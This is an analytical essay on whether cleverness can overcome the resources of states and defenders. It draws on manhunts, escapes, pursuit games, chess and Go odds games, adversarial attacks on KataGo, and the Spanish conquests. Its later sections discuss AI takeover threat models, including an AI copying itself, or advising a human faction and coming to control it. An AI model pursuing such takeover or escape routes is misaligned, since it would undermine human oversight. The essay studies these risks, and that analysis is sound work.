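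Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer, murdered 13 people in California in the 1970s and 1980s. Police kept DNA from the crime scenes but could not match it to anyone. In 2018, investigators compared it with DNA profiles that people had uploaded to trace their ancestry, found some of his distant relatives and worked through their family trees until they reached him. DeAngelo could not have guarded against this method in 1980, because it did not exist, and he had no way to stop his relatives from uploading their DNA later.

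But the method did not help his victims, and he was 72 when police arrested him. Stored records prevent harm only if the adversary leaves traces where the defender can look and acts slowly enough for somebody to read them in time. If the attack takes an afternoon, the records may only help explain it afterwards.

### Infrastructure

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with other groups in society, such as having someone beheaded on a whim. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

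A state can have a lot of one kind of power and little of the other. A Roman emperor's despotic power was almost unlimited, but he had trouble reaching distant subjects. Modern democracies have little despotic power and a great deal of infrastructural power. Mann wrote in 1984, before most people had a mobile phone, that officials in these democracies could tax wages at source, call up stored information about almost anyone and enforce a decision within the day nearly anywhere in the country.

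A fugitive encounters the state's infrastructural power when he tries to live normally. He needs papers to rent a flat, an account to receive a salary, and an airport or a main road to travel quickly. Each of these is a chokepoint, which is a place, supplier or service that an adversary must use and that the defender can watch or close. Police who can't find him may still know which chokepoints he will have to use.

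He can do without these services, but at a disadvantage. Kaczynski did without most of them in his cabin, but he still needed the post to reach many of his victims. Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, spent years in a compound in Pakistan that had no telephone or internet connection. He relied on couriers, and American intelligence found the compound by tracing one of them. Both men stayed free for a long time, but living outside the networks made them slower and made bin Laden depend heavily on a few people.

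This kind of power has a limit that matters for cleverer adversaries. Mann argues that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against dominant ones. For example, a phone company is much harder to cut off than one of its subscribers.

A state's techniques also spread to others. In Mesopotamia, scribes at the storehouses of city-states developed writing to record property and debts, and early empires used it to strengthen their rule. By about 1000 BC, traders, village priests and small city-states had adopted simpler alphabets, and their power came to rival that of the empires. Mann finds the same pattern in other techniques, including some that private companies invented and states later copied. An adversary that can build its own networks, or take over the state's, no longer has to pass through the chokepoints.

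### Prior positioning

At Farm Hall, the British installed the microphones before the scientists arrived. Whoever is in place first can choose the building, fit the locks and decide what happens by default, so a prisoner who does nothing stays in prison. To get out, he has to obtain tools and use them to change something, among guards who know what a normal day looks like. If he fails, they repair the weakness he found and watch him more closely.

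States also write the rules, and they can change them when someone finds a way around them. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Customers used to avoid the report by splitting a large sum into several smaller ones, so in 1986 Congress made the splitting itself a crime. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, pleaded guilty to it in 2015 after making a long series of cash withdrawals just below the reporting threshold to conceal hush-money payments.

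The Soviet Union showed how far a state can take this advantage. Its secret police ran prison laboratories and design bureaus, called sharashkas, that put captive scientists and engineers to work. They arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, in 1937, and the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev a year later. Korolev lost many of his teeth to scurvy in the Kolyma labour camps before officials moved him to a sharashka in Moscow, where Tupolev was designing the bomber that entered service as the Tu-2. The authorities released Tupolev in 1941 and Korolev in 1944, and Korolev later led the work that put the first satellite and the first human into orbit.

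Leon Theremin, who invented the electronic instrument that bears his name, was another prisoner. He designed a listening device that needed no power supply of its own. In August 1945, while the British were recording Heisenberg, Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden seal with the device inside. The seal hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952.

The secret police could not have designed a bomber, but they controlled the engineers' food, knew where their families lived, and could send an unhelpful man back to the camps. They could judge an engineer's work by consulting other engineers or watching a test flight. Mann puts the Soviet Union close to a type of state he calls authoritarian, which has a great deal of both despotic and infrastructural power. A sharashka needed despotic power to imprison Tupolev on invented charges and infrastructural power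 to keep a working design bureau supplied. It also needed prisoners who cared about food, family and release. The police could have held a man who cared about none of these just as securely, but he would have been useless to them as an engineer.

### Los Alamos

Most of the scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, had come willingly, so the US Army's main security task was to keep what they knew secret. It fenced the site and gave residents a single postal address, P.O. Box 1663 in Santa Fe. Censors read the mail, and coloured badges showed how much each employee was allowed to know.

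General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted strict compartments, in which people knew only what their jobs required. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thousands of operators adjusted dials without knowing that their machines were separating uranium. Even a clever operator cannot betray a secret she has never learned, although she may be able to work it out.

Compartments also cause problems. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, later recalled that people at Oak Ridge were handling uranium dangerously because nobody had told them how it could set off a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to insist on explaining it to them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, won scientists there more freedom to discuss each other's work, because they could not otherwise solve the design problems quickly. This made them more productive, but it also put more secrets within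 reach of insiders such as Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who spied for the Soviet Union.

Feynman also amused himself by testing the fence. Workmen had cut a hole in it to save themselves a walk. He went out through the gate, came back in through the hole, and repeated this until the sergeant on duty wondered why Feynman kept leaving but never came in. The sergeant needed only a rough count of who had passed, and no physics, to see that something was wrong. But Feynman wanted to be noticed, and the count would have missed anyone who used the hole in both directions.

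### How often do prisoners escape?

American state prisons recorded 14,305 escapes in 1993, equal to about 1.8% of their prisoners, and 6,530 in 1998, or about 0.6%. Most of the escapees did nothing ingenious. The totals include prisoners who walked away from low-security sites or failed to return from leave.

Escapes from the most secure prisons are much rarer. At Alcatraz, the island prison in San Francisco Bay, 36 men took part in 14 attempts between 1934 and 1963. Officers recaptured 23 and shot six dead. Two drowned, and the other five disappeared and probably drowned as well. Nobody has escaped from ADX Florence, the federal government's highest-security prison, since it opened in 1994.

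A prisoner who tunnels out of a camp may still be in territory the state controls. In March 1944, 76 Allied airmen escaped through a tunnel from Stalag Luft III, a German prisoner-of-war camp. Hundreds of prisoners had worked on the plan for about a year, digging tunnels, forging papers and sewing civilian clothes. Once outside, the escapers had to cross a hostile country in winter, on foot or on trains where officials checked their papers. Three got home. The Germans recaptured the other 73 and murdered 50 of them.

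Escape statistics do not record intelligence, so they cannot show whether clever prisoners are better at escaping. Individual cases suggest that having an accomplice may matter more than intelligence. At Clinton, a prison employee smuggled hacksaw blades to Matt and Sweat inside frozen meat. She had also agreed to drive the getaway car, but she did not turn up, so they left on foot. Joaquín Guzmán, the Mexican drug lord known as El Chapo, escaped from maximum-security prisons twice. Corrupt staff helped him in 2001, and in 2015 his associates dug a tunnel about a mile long to the shower in his cell. The Mexican authorities took 13 years to recapture him the first time and six months the second.

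### What each advantage requires

Some of the state's advantages depend on the same conditions, so an unusual adversary can weaken several at once. A man who needed no money or shelter could avoid most chokepoints and would have less to fear from a court. An adversary with many loyal helpers could act in several places at the same time and might already have someone inside the prison.

| Advantage | What it allows the state to do | What must be true of the adversary | How the condition can fail |
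|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Compel banks, carriers and witnesses; threaten punishment | Fears punishment; depends on other people | The attacker expects to die, or witnesses fear him more than the court |
| Numbers | Watch without a break; follow many leads at once | Has one body, which must sleep | Many conspirators act in different places |
| Surveillance | Listen in; search old records once suspicion arises | Acts slowly and leaves traces that someone can read in time | The attack is over before anyone looks |
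| Infrastructure | Watch or close services that nearly everyone uses | Needs money, shelter and transport | The adversary lives without them or has its own network |
| Prior positioning | Choose the ground, the rules and the locks in advance | Depends on people loyal to the state; acts slowly enough for guards to repair weaknesses | A guard or employee changes sides |

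## How much cleverness can numbers, information and position offset?

Games can help show how much cleverness each advantage offsets, which the history of manhunts cannot do because nobody can rerun a manhunt with a cleverer fugitive. A theorem about a pursuit game holds against every possible opponent, including one who never makes a mistake. Contests between people and game-playing programs prove less, but they give rough measurements of how much skill a given head start offsets.

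### Games the defender can solve in advance

A child who has memorised the right replies in noughts and crosses will at least draw with any opponent, however brilliant. In game theory, the value of a game is the result each side can guarantee whatever the other does, which here is a draw. Once a player has a strategy that secures that result, the opponent gains nothing from being cleverer.

A fixed list of replies fails in games where a player gains by predicting the other. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. One wins if the sides match, and the other if they differ. A clever opponent will soon spot any pattern in a player's choices, but a player who tosses the coin has no pattern and will win half the time on average against anyone. In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that in every finite game between two players with directly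 opposed interests, each can guarantee a certain average result however well the other plays, as long as both may choose at random.

The same reasoning can protect property. Suppose one warehouse holds goods worth $3 million and another holds goods worth $1 million. A guard can watch only one each night, and always stops a burglary at the one he watches. If he always watches the richer warehouse, a burglar who works this out will take $1 million from the other. If he instead picks at random each night, with a ¾ chance of watching the richer one, the burglar can expect ¼ × $3 million there or ¾ × $1 million at the other. Both come to $750,000, so even a smarter burglar can't expect to take more.

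The guard still expects to lose $750,000 whenever a burglar comes. Some games favour the adversary even when the defender plays perfectly. The guard must also keep the choice hidden until the burglar commits. A burglar who can see where the guard is standing will get at least $1 million every time, so knowing the guard's position is worth at least $250,000 to him.

Chess and Go have values too, but nobody can work out a strategy that secures them. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, to surround territory. David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the largest board anyone has solved rigorously is 5 by 5, or possibly 5 by 6. He thinks a proof for 7 by 7 is probably beyond current computers.

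*Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the difficulty. The rules forbid repeating an earlier position, so the winner can depend on the history of the game. The paper proves that working out who wins on a board of any size, given a compressed record of that history, is complete for exponential space, which means the memory any general method needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Neither player in a real game can rely on a guaranteed result, so the one who judges positions better usually wins.

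### Cops and robbers

Some games much larger than noughts and crosses still have simple winning strategies. In cops and robbers, the board is a network of places joined by roads. The cops choose their starting places, and then the robber chooses his. The two sides take turns, and each player can move along one road or stay put. The cops win if one of them lands on the robber. Everyone can see everyone else, and both sides play optimally in the standard game, as *Capturing an Invisible Robber using Separators* (2025) describes it. The cop number of a network is the smallest number of cops that can always catch the robber.

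One cop is enough on a tree, which is a network without loops, because the robber eventually reaches a dead end. On a loop of four or more places, a robber can evade one cop forever, but two cops can trap him. The best-known result concerns planar networks, which can be drawn on paper without any roads crossing, like the street map of a town with no bridges or tunnels. Martin Aigner and Michael Fromme proved in 1984 that three cops are enough on any connected planar network, with an argument that *Cops and robber in graphs with bounded vertex cover number* (2026) calls beautifully simple. Their result holds even if the town has a million junctions and the robber plays perfectly.

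The proof uses the fact that one cop can guard any shortest route between two places. The cop stands at the place on the route that is as far from its start as the robber is, or at the far end if the robber is further away than that. The robber's distance from the start changes by at most one step each turn, so the cop can keep up. If the robber steps onto the route, the cop is at most one step away and catches him. Two cops can therefore fence the robber in by guarding two routes while the third takes up a new route inside the fence. This shrinks the robber's territory and frees one of the cops to do the same again.

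The cops only need to see the robber, know the map and follow a simple rule, so they never have to guess what he is planning.

More tangled networks may need more cops. *Cops and robber in graphs with bounded vertex cover number* gives an upper limit of (4*g* + 10)/3 cops for a network of genus *g*. The genus is at most the number of bridges needed to stop the network's roads from crossing, so 16 cops would be enough for a network that needs ten bridges. For networks in general, Henri Meyniel conjectured in 1985 that the number of cops needed grows no faster than the square root of the number of places. If so, a network of a million places would need at most some fixed multiple of 1,000 cops. Dias do Couto still listed this as a conjecture in June 2026, in *On Meyniel's Conjecture in Random Hypergraphs*.

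### What surveillance is worth

The rule for guarding a route works only if the cop knows where the robber is. To measure how much that knowledge helps, mathematicians use a version of the game in which everyone moves much faster. *Fast and Furious* (Fluck and Philipps, 2025) describes the rules. The searchers travel as if by helicopter. Some lift off and announce where they will land, the robber runs as far as he likes along any route that no remaining searcher blocks, and then the searchers land. They have to catch what the paper calls a "smart and omniscient robber".

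The number of searchers needed depends on the shape of the network. One measure of that shape, pathwidth, comes from covering the network with a sequence of overlapping groups of places. The two ends of every road must appear together in some group, and each place must appear in a single unbroken run of groups. The pathwidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the groups are chosen to make that size as small as possible. Treewidth is defined the same way, except that the groups may branch like a tree instead of following one line.

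The number of searchers needed to catch the robber is the network's treewidth plus one if they can see him, and its pathwidth plus one if they can't. The groups of nodes that define these widths are in effect the places where the searchers stand at each stage. Seeing the robber lets the team skip every branch he is not in, where it would otherwise have to sweep the whole network in a single line.

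A road that forks in two, with each branch forking again until there are ten levels below the first fork, forms a complete binary tree of height 10. This network has 2,047 places and a treewidth of 1, so two searchers can catch a robber they can see. One lands on the first fork and sees which way the robber has gone. The other lands on the next fork on that side, which frees the first to move ahead, and they catch the robber after at most 11 landings. If they can't see the robber, the search takes one more person than the network's pathwidth. *Discrete-time treatment number of binary trees* (2026) gives the pathwidth of such a tree as half its height, rounded up, which is 5 here, so the search takes six people.

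| Height of the tree | Places | Searchers needed if the robber is visible | Searchers needed if he is invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 2 | 6 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 2 | 11 |

The taller the tree, the more surveillance reduces the number of searchers needed, but even a team that cannot see the robber stays small. Its plan has to work against every route he might take. *A polynomial bound on the pathwidth of graphs* (2025) makes this explicit by defining an invisible robber as one who already knows every future move of the searchers. Six searchers would still catch him on the tree of height 10.

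Speed can help the robber where cleverness does not. Fluck and Philipps give an example in which a road with *s* stops connects each pair of hubs. In one version of the game, the robber moves only when a searcher is about to land on him. Three searchers can catch him if he covers at most *s* steps per round, however many hubs there are. If he can cover one more step, he can always reach a free hub and escape as long as there are fewer searchers than hubs. With 100 hubs, that extra step raises the number of searchers needed from three to at least 100.

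### Lanchester's laws

The robber in these games never fights back. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester asked how numbers trade against quality when both sides shoot. Let *D* and *A* be the numbers of defenders and adversaries, and let *p* and *q* be the rates at which each defender and each adversary puts opponents out of action. If everyone can aim at any opponent, each side's losses depend on the size of the other side:

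d*D*/d*t* = −*qA* and d*A*/d*t* = −*pD*.

It follows that *pD*² − *qA*² stays constant throughout the fight, so the defenders win if *pD*² is greater than *qA*². This is Lanchester's square law. Because the numbers are squared, three times as many defenders can offset adversaries who are nine times as effective individually. A larger force does more damage and spreads the damage it suffers over more people.

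In a narrow pass, where people can fight only one against one, the extra defenders have to wait their turn. Lanchester's linear law then applies, and the defenders win only if *pD* is greater than *qA*. Three times the numbers now offset only three times the effectiveness. Suppose 300 defenders meet 100 adversaries who are each four times as effective. The defenders win with about 224 people left under the square law, but the adversaries win with 25 left under the linear law.

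Real battles fit these laws unevenly. J.H. Engel showed in 1954 that the square law matched American losses on Iwo Jima well. In 2004, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes compared the laws with daily records from the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and found that none fitted particularly well or consistently better than the others. The equations ignore that soldiers hide, dig in, retreat and surrender. The exact factor of nine is therefore not very reliable, but the contrast between the laws is still useful. A hundred officers can search a forest at once, but they mostly have to take turns questioning a single suspect.

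### Can many weaker minds equal a few stronger ones?

In Lanchester's model, numbers can make up for soldiers' poorer shooting, but it is less clear that they can make up for differences in how well people think. An optimist can argue that enough people with an IQ of 100, given enough time, can surely do whatever one person with an IQ of 101 can do. Enough people at 101 can match one person at 102, and so on, so a large enough crowd of average people should be able to match any genius. A sceptic seems to need a point on the scale where a tiny difference in intelligence makes possible a task that no number of slightly less able people could manage.

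But these steps are hard to link. Matching one person at 102 takes a team of people at 101, and the optimist must then replace each member of that team with a crowd that works as smoothly as one person, which crowds are bad at doing. If a solution depends on noticing that two facts fit together, somebody has to have both facts in mind. Dividing them between two people may mean that nobody notices the connection.

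Even if the steps link up, the crowd needed may be impossibly large. The average American police officer scores about 45 IQ points below the high-IQ group in Oleson's survey. If each point required 10% more people, 73 officers could make up the difference. If each point required twice as many people, it would take about 35 trillion. Nobody has measured the true rate, and it must vary a lot between tasks. Detectives can divide a thousand tips among themselves almost perfectly, but physicists could not have divided up the discovery of general relativity that way.

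Greater numbers can also make mistakes more likely. If 101 officers each have a 60% chance of judging a suspect's story correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the suspect lies well enough to cut each officer's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves over the internet. They had a day for each move, strong young players to suggest ideas, and a forum in which to analyse them. The crowd held out for 62 moves before it lost. It played far better than its average member could have, but it relied heavily on its best members. Many in the crowd could probably understand why Kasparov's moves were good after he had made them. A defender who only has to recognise a dangerous plan, not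 invent one, may be able to cope with a larger gap in ability.

### Chess with a piece missing

In an odds game, the stronger player starts without one of their pieces, so these games can measure how much material a given amount of skill is worth. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, has special versions for playing at odds. No human can compete with the best chess programs on equal terms, but players' ratings show how good a human has to be to compete with an extra piece. International Masters are usually rated around 2,400, grandmasters around 2,500 or more, and the world's best players a little over 2,800. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% on average.

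A perfect chess player with an extra rook would almost certainly win every game. In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem, rated from 1,900 to 2,463, were given this advantage in 31 games against the program Leela. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at the speed of blitz (very fast chess) and played up to 12 games at once. Leela still won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Most of the humans did not play well enough to win with the extra rook. Those who won all scored at least 97% on an automatic measure of accuracy, and some who scored 90% to 92% lost.

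The project estimates that in slow games, with an hour and a half to think, an extra rook makes a fair match for a player rated about 2,400, roughly an International Master. An extra knight does so for a player rated about 2,600. The same material is worth much less when players have less time. In games with three minutes a player and two extra seconds a move, the program played without one of its rooks against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and won 39, drew 11 and lost nine. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost a 14-game match by 9.5 to 4.5 despite having an extra rook.

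Larger advantages do eventually win. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the program gave up its queen for a knight. Titled players played more than 400 games against it, with three minutes per side plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700, won the prize for a winning score, beating the program 20 to 14.

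The project's grandmaster, Larry Kaufman, explains that the program often steered for blocked positions, where the human could not easily win without giving back material. In Jerusalem, the winners simplified into endgames. Having fewer pieces leaves fewer plans to consider, which brings the game closer to one a person can solve. A defender who only needs to avoid losing has an easier task still. Players in the queen-for-knight contest could draw fairly easily by repeating moves, because the program usually allowed this when it was far behind.

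Simplifying also worked in Go. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) put the handicap at about 17 points of territory. Shin had five hours a game plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin lost the first game heavily. He began the second with a long, established sequence of moves that settled much of the board early, and won by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributed his comeback to avoiding fights and building territory.

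These results measure the gap in one narrow skill, and the extra material a human needs to offset that gap changes as programs improve. For decades, chess players assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine.

### Weak programs that beat superhuman Go programs

Shin needed a head start, but much weaker players have beaten KataGo without one by finding flaws in its play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well. In the most effective attack, the program let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the program's own groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo misjudged how safe ring-shaped groups were and defended them too late. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer.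 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo in 2023.

The attackers had an advantage that few police forces have. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position as often as they liked, and they trained against a frozen copy that did not learn from its defeats.

KataGo's developer then tried to repair the weakness by adding examples of the attack to the program's training, and the retrained program no longer lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) adapted that attacker using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and brought its win rate back to 92%. They also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not legally recapture in time to avoid a serious loss.

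Tseng and colleagues next trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games. More calculation before each move helped the defender, but the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when the defender ran 65,536 steps of search per move. Using a different type of neural network from KataGo's did not remove the weakness either.

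In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, since unusual positions can combine in too many ways to cover them all. People usually understand ring-shaped groups after a few examples, but the program seems to need a huge number.

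Detailed knowledge of one weakness can be enough for a defender to beat an adversary with more general skill. But a weak adversary can exploit a strong defender in the same way. In the Go experiments, each side could usually beat a fixed version of the other given time to study it, so it mattered a great deal which side could adapt last.

### What the models leave out

The limit of $750,000 applies only if the burglar chooses between the two warehouses. He could instead bribe the guard, start a fire across town, or rob the lorry before it arrives. The cleverer he is, the more likely he is to find an option the guard never considered, and the calculation puts no limit on what he could gain from it. A police chief also has to consider whether an officer might change sides, which chess pieces can't do.

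Adversaries can also change the map. Three cops are enough in a town without bridges or tunnels, provided the robber can't add new routes. Guzmán's associates added one by digging a tunnel to the shower in his cell. The defender can change the map too, and whoever controls the territory usually has more ways to do so. In the helicopter version of the game, closing a road never increases the number of searchers needed.

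The pursuit games have only one robber, and Lanchester's equations assume neither side gains recruits during the fight. Under the square law, an adversary who triples in number becomes nine times as strong. A gang leader can recruit only slowly, and anyone he approaches might inform on him, but an AI system with access to enough computers might be able to copy itself in minutes.

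## When has superior skill overcome superior resources?

If cleverness readily overcame resources, the cleverest people should by now hold most resources, but as Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, physicists do not run the world. In his view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government as legitimate, and his skill at scheming matters little. Patel also warns that games such as Go are misleading because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning. This is a fair criticism of any argument based on the chess results.

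He claims that training an AI system to be very good at a task such as coding does little to give it the skills that win power among people, though he doesn't deny that such a system could seek power.

### The test scores of people in power

Sweden has unusually good evidence on how clever powerful people are, because for decades its army tested nearly every man at about 18. A four-part test measured cognitive ability, and a psychologist's interview gave a separate "noncognitive" score for qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer's *Are CEOs born leaders?* matched the scores of 1.3 million men with company records and found that about 26,000 of them had become chief executives.

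The median chief executive of a company with more than about $1.3 billion in assets scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He scored higher than 92% in noncognitive ability and was taller than 74%. By the paper's estimates, an extra centimetre of height raised a man's chances of becoming a chief executive about as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

Politicians have similar scores. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) found that male mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the army's cognitive test and male members of parliament 0.84, equivalent to IQs of about 110 and 113. Doctors and economists scored higher but earned less than members of parliament or the heads of large firms.

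| Occupation (Swedish men) | Mean cognitive score, from 1 to 9 | Annual earnings, in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640,000 |

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman use these figures to argue that AI systems would have no overwhelming advantage as leaders. If processing information quickly were the key to running companies or countries, they write, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. They think leaders gain less from extra intelligence because long-term plans depend on events that nobody can predict. A better weather model greatly improves tomorrow's forecast but barely improves the forecast for a day next year. AI would therefore have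 its biggest advantage in work that people can check soon after it is done, such as designing a bridge. Humans could use such AI engineers against any AI system that pursued its own long-term plans.

The test of the top 0.1% is too demanding, though. Suppose companies always hired the most suitable person in every thousand, and intelligence correlated at 0.6 with suitability, which is strong. Their hires would have an average IQ of about 130, while the top 0.1% starts at about 146. Leaders can fall well short of genius even where intelligence matters a great deal, because employers also want other qualities and few people excel at everything. The Swedish scores fit a correlation nearer 0.3, which would give an average of about 115.

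A correlation of that size still makes a large difference in who gets the top jobs. In the data from Adams and colleagues, 17% of the heads of large companies came from the top 4% of men in cognitive ability, so men in that group were about five times as likely as other men to head a large company. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the gap in scores between politicians and their own siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. Family background therefore explains only part of the politicians' advantage.

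For every head of a large company, more than 100 men with a better combination of scores than the median head were working in lower management. Some of them may not have wanted power. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues considered this explanation, since the top job brings a lot of pressure and uncertainty. But it seems unlikely that nearly all of these men were content to stay in lower management, so luck, connections and skills that the army did not measure must also count for a lot.

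We can't learn much from this about a mind far outside the human range. The army gave the same top score to the best 4% of men, so its test can't even distinguish a bright engineer from a great physicist.

Intelligence may also help groups more than individuals. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who has argued that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income but strongly related to how well a country does. Richard Trevithick, who built an early high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain gained an empire partly because it had many people like him. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than it seems, since wealth buys schooling and health care that raise test scores. But if intelligence does help groups more, Patel's argument is less reassuring. One reader replied that thousands of near-identical copies of an AI model could pursue a goal together. Patel himself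 expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and they could gain a lot of power that way without having to outwit anyone.

A schemer who works through other people also has to rely on what they tell him. The New Atlantis uses Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example. Putin planned it with a small circle of advisers. Informants, spies and senior officers each told their superiors what they wanted to hear. He expected far less resistance than his army met. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro both won, though they depended on other people at least as heavily.

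### Cortés and Pizarro

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and more than 200,000 people lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On his way inland, Cortés fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who hated the Aztecs. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him in the capital, where Cortés took him hostage and began to rule through him.

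The expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice its size to arrest Cortés. He defeated it and enlisted the survivors. In the summer of 1520, the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. Cortés took refuge with his allies in the city-state of Tlaxcala, returned the next year and captured Tenochtitlan after a siege.

Steel, horses and gunpowder helped, but they can't explain this result on their own. For 500 Spaniards to match 80,000 Aztecs under Lanchester's square law, each would have had to be 25,600 times as effective as an opponent. Cortés never fought at such odds for long. When the final assault began in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took the city, and the two sides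 may have been nearly equal in number.

Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, who had just defeated his brother in a civil war, agreed to meet him because Pizarro claimed to come in peace. The Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa's retinue, captured him and gave orders through him for months before killing him. They then allied with some of the Inca generals, took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through puppet emperors.

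### Are the conquests a precedent for AI takeover?

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that the conquests by Cortés and Pizarro are precedents for takeover. He adds a third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s. Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his opponents had more cannons and gunpowder.

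Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and taught them to use it. He thinks the invaders also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy from experience. Pizarro could study what Cortés had done, while the Incas had never dealt with anyone like either man. On this view, an AI system could take over without godlike technology or irresistible powers of persuasion. It might advise one human faction in a war against the others and end up in charge of the winners.

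In the comments below the essay, a critic objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro and killed an emperor and his heir, setting off the civil war from which Atahualpa had just emerged. The critic added that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans already had immunity to the same diseases. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured Moctezuma and found his main allies. He argued that even an epidemic that killed 90% of the population would only have reduced the odds from 10,000 to one to 1,000 to one.

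The point about timing is good for Mexico, but in Peru the epidemic came before the conquest. The arithmetic is less convincing, because an epidemic that kills commanders and heirs can cripple a state out of proportion to the number of deaths. But smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, so it doesn't fully explain why his side won the siege. It may better explain why the Spaniards could dominate those allies afterwards.

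Kokotajlo conceded that such conquests might require times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long books on the subject. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said the reading had not changed his overall opinion.

The allies are a bigger problem for his argument than the disease. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and infantilised the local population. Such writers had good reason to exaggerate Cortés's brilliance and treat his allies as followers. Tlaxcala had been at war with the Aztecs for decades, and its leaders may well have seen 500 armed strangers as help in their own war. If so, much of the skill on the winning side was theirs, although they misjudged what the Spaniards would do to them afterwards.

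### Which advantage failed first?

The Aztec state first lost the loyalty of its neighbours and subjects. Moctezuma's envoys had met the Spaniards on the coast, so he knew where they were and roughly how many had come. But the Aztecs usually left conquered rulers in place and collected tribute from them. They had little of what Mann calls infrastructural power, and a whole city-state could change sides at once, adding its forces to the invaders'.

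Atahualpa's armies in Peru were still intact when Pizarro captured him. But they took orders from him alone, and an attack might have got him killed, so the Spaniards only had to control him.

Both emperors let armed strangers get close, apparently because they did not expect a small party surrounded by thousands of warriors to seize its host. Neither kidnapping was a superhuman strategy, since anyone could understand it after seeing it once, and a ruler who had seen it could prevent it by keeping such visitors at a distance.

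Later opponents of the Spaniards did learn. In 1536 one of the puppet emperors, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he failed to retake Cuzco. In Chile, a young Mapuche named Lautaro worked as a servant to the governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and saw how the Spanish cavalry fought. He ran away and led the army that killed Valdivia in 1553. The Mapuche had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture, and most of their territory stayed independent for about three centuries.

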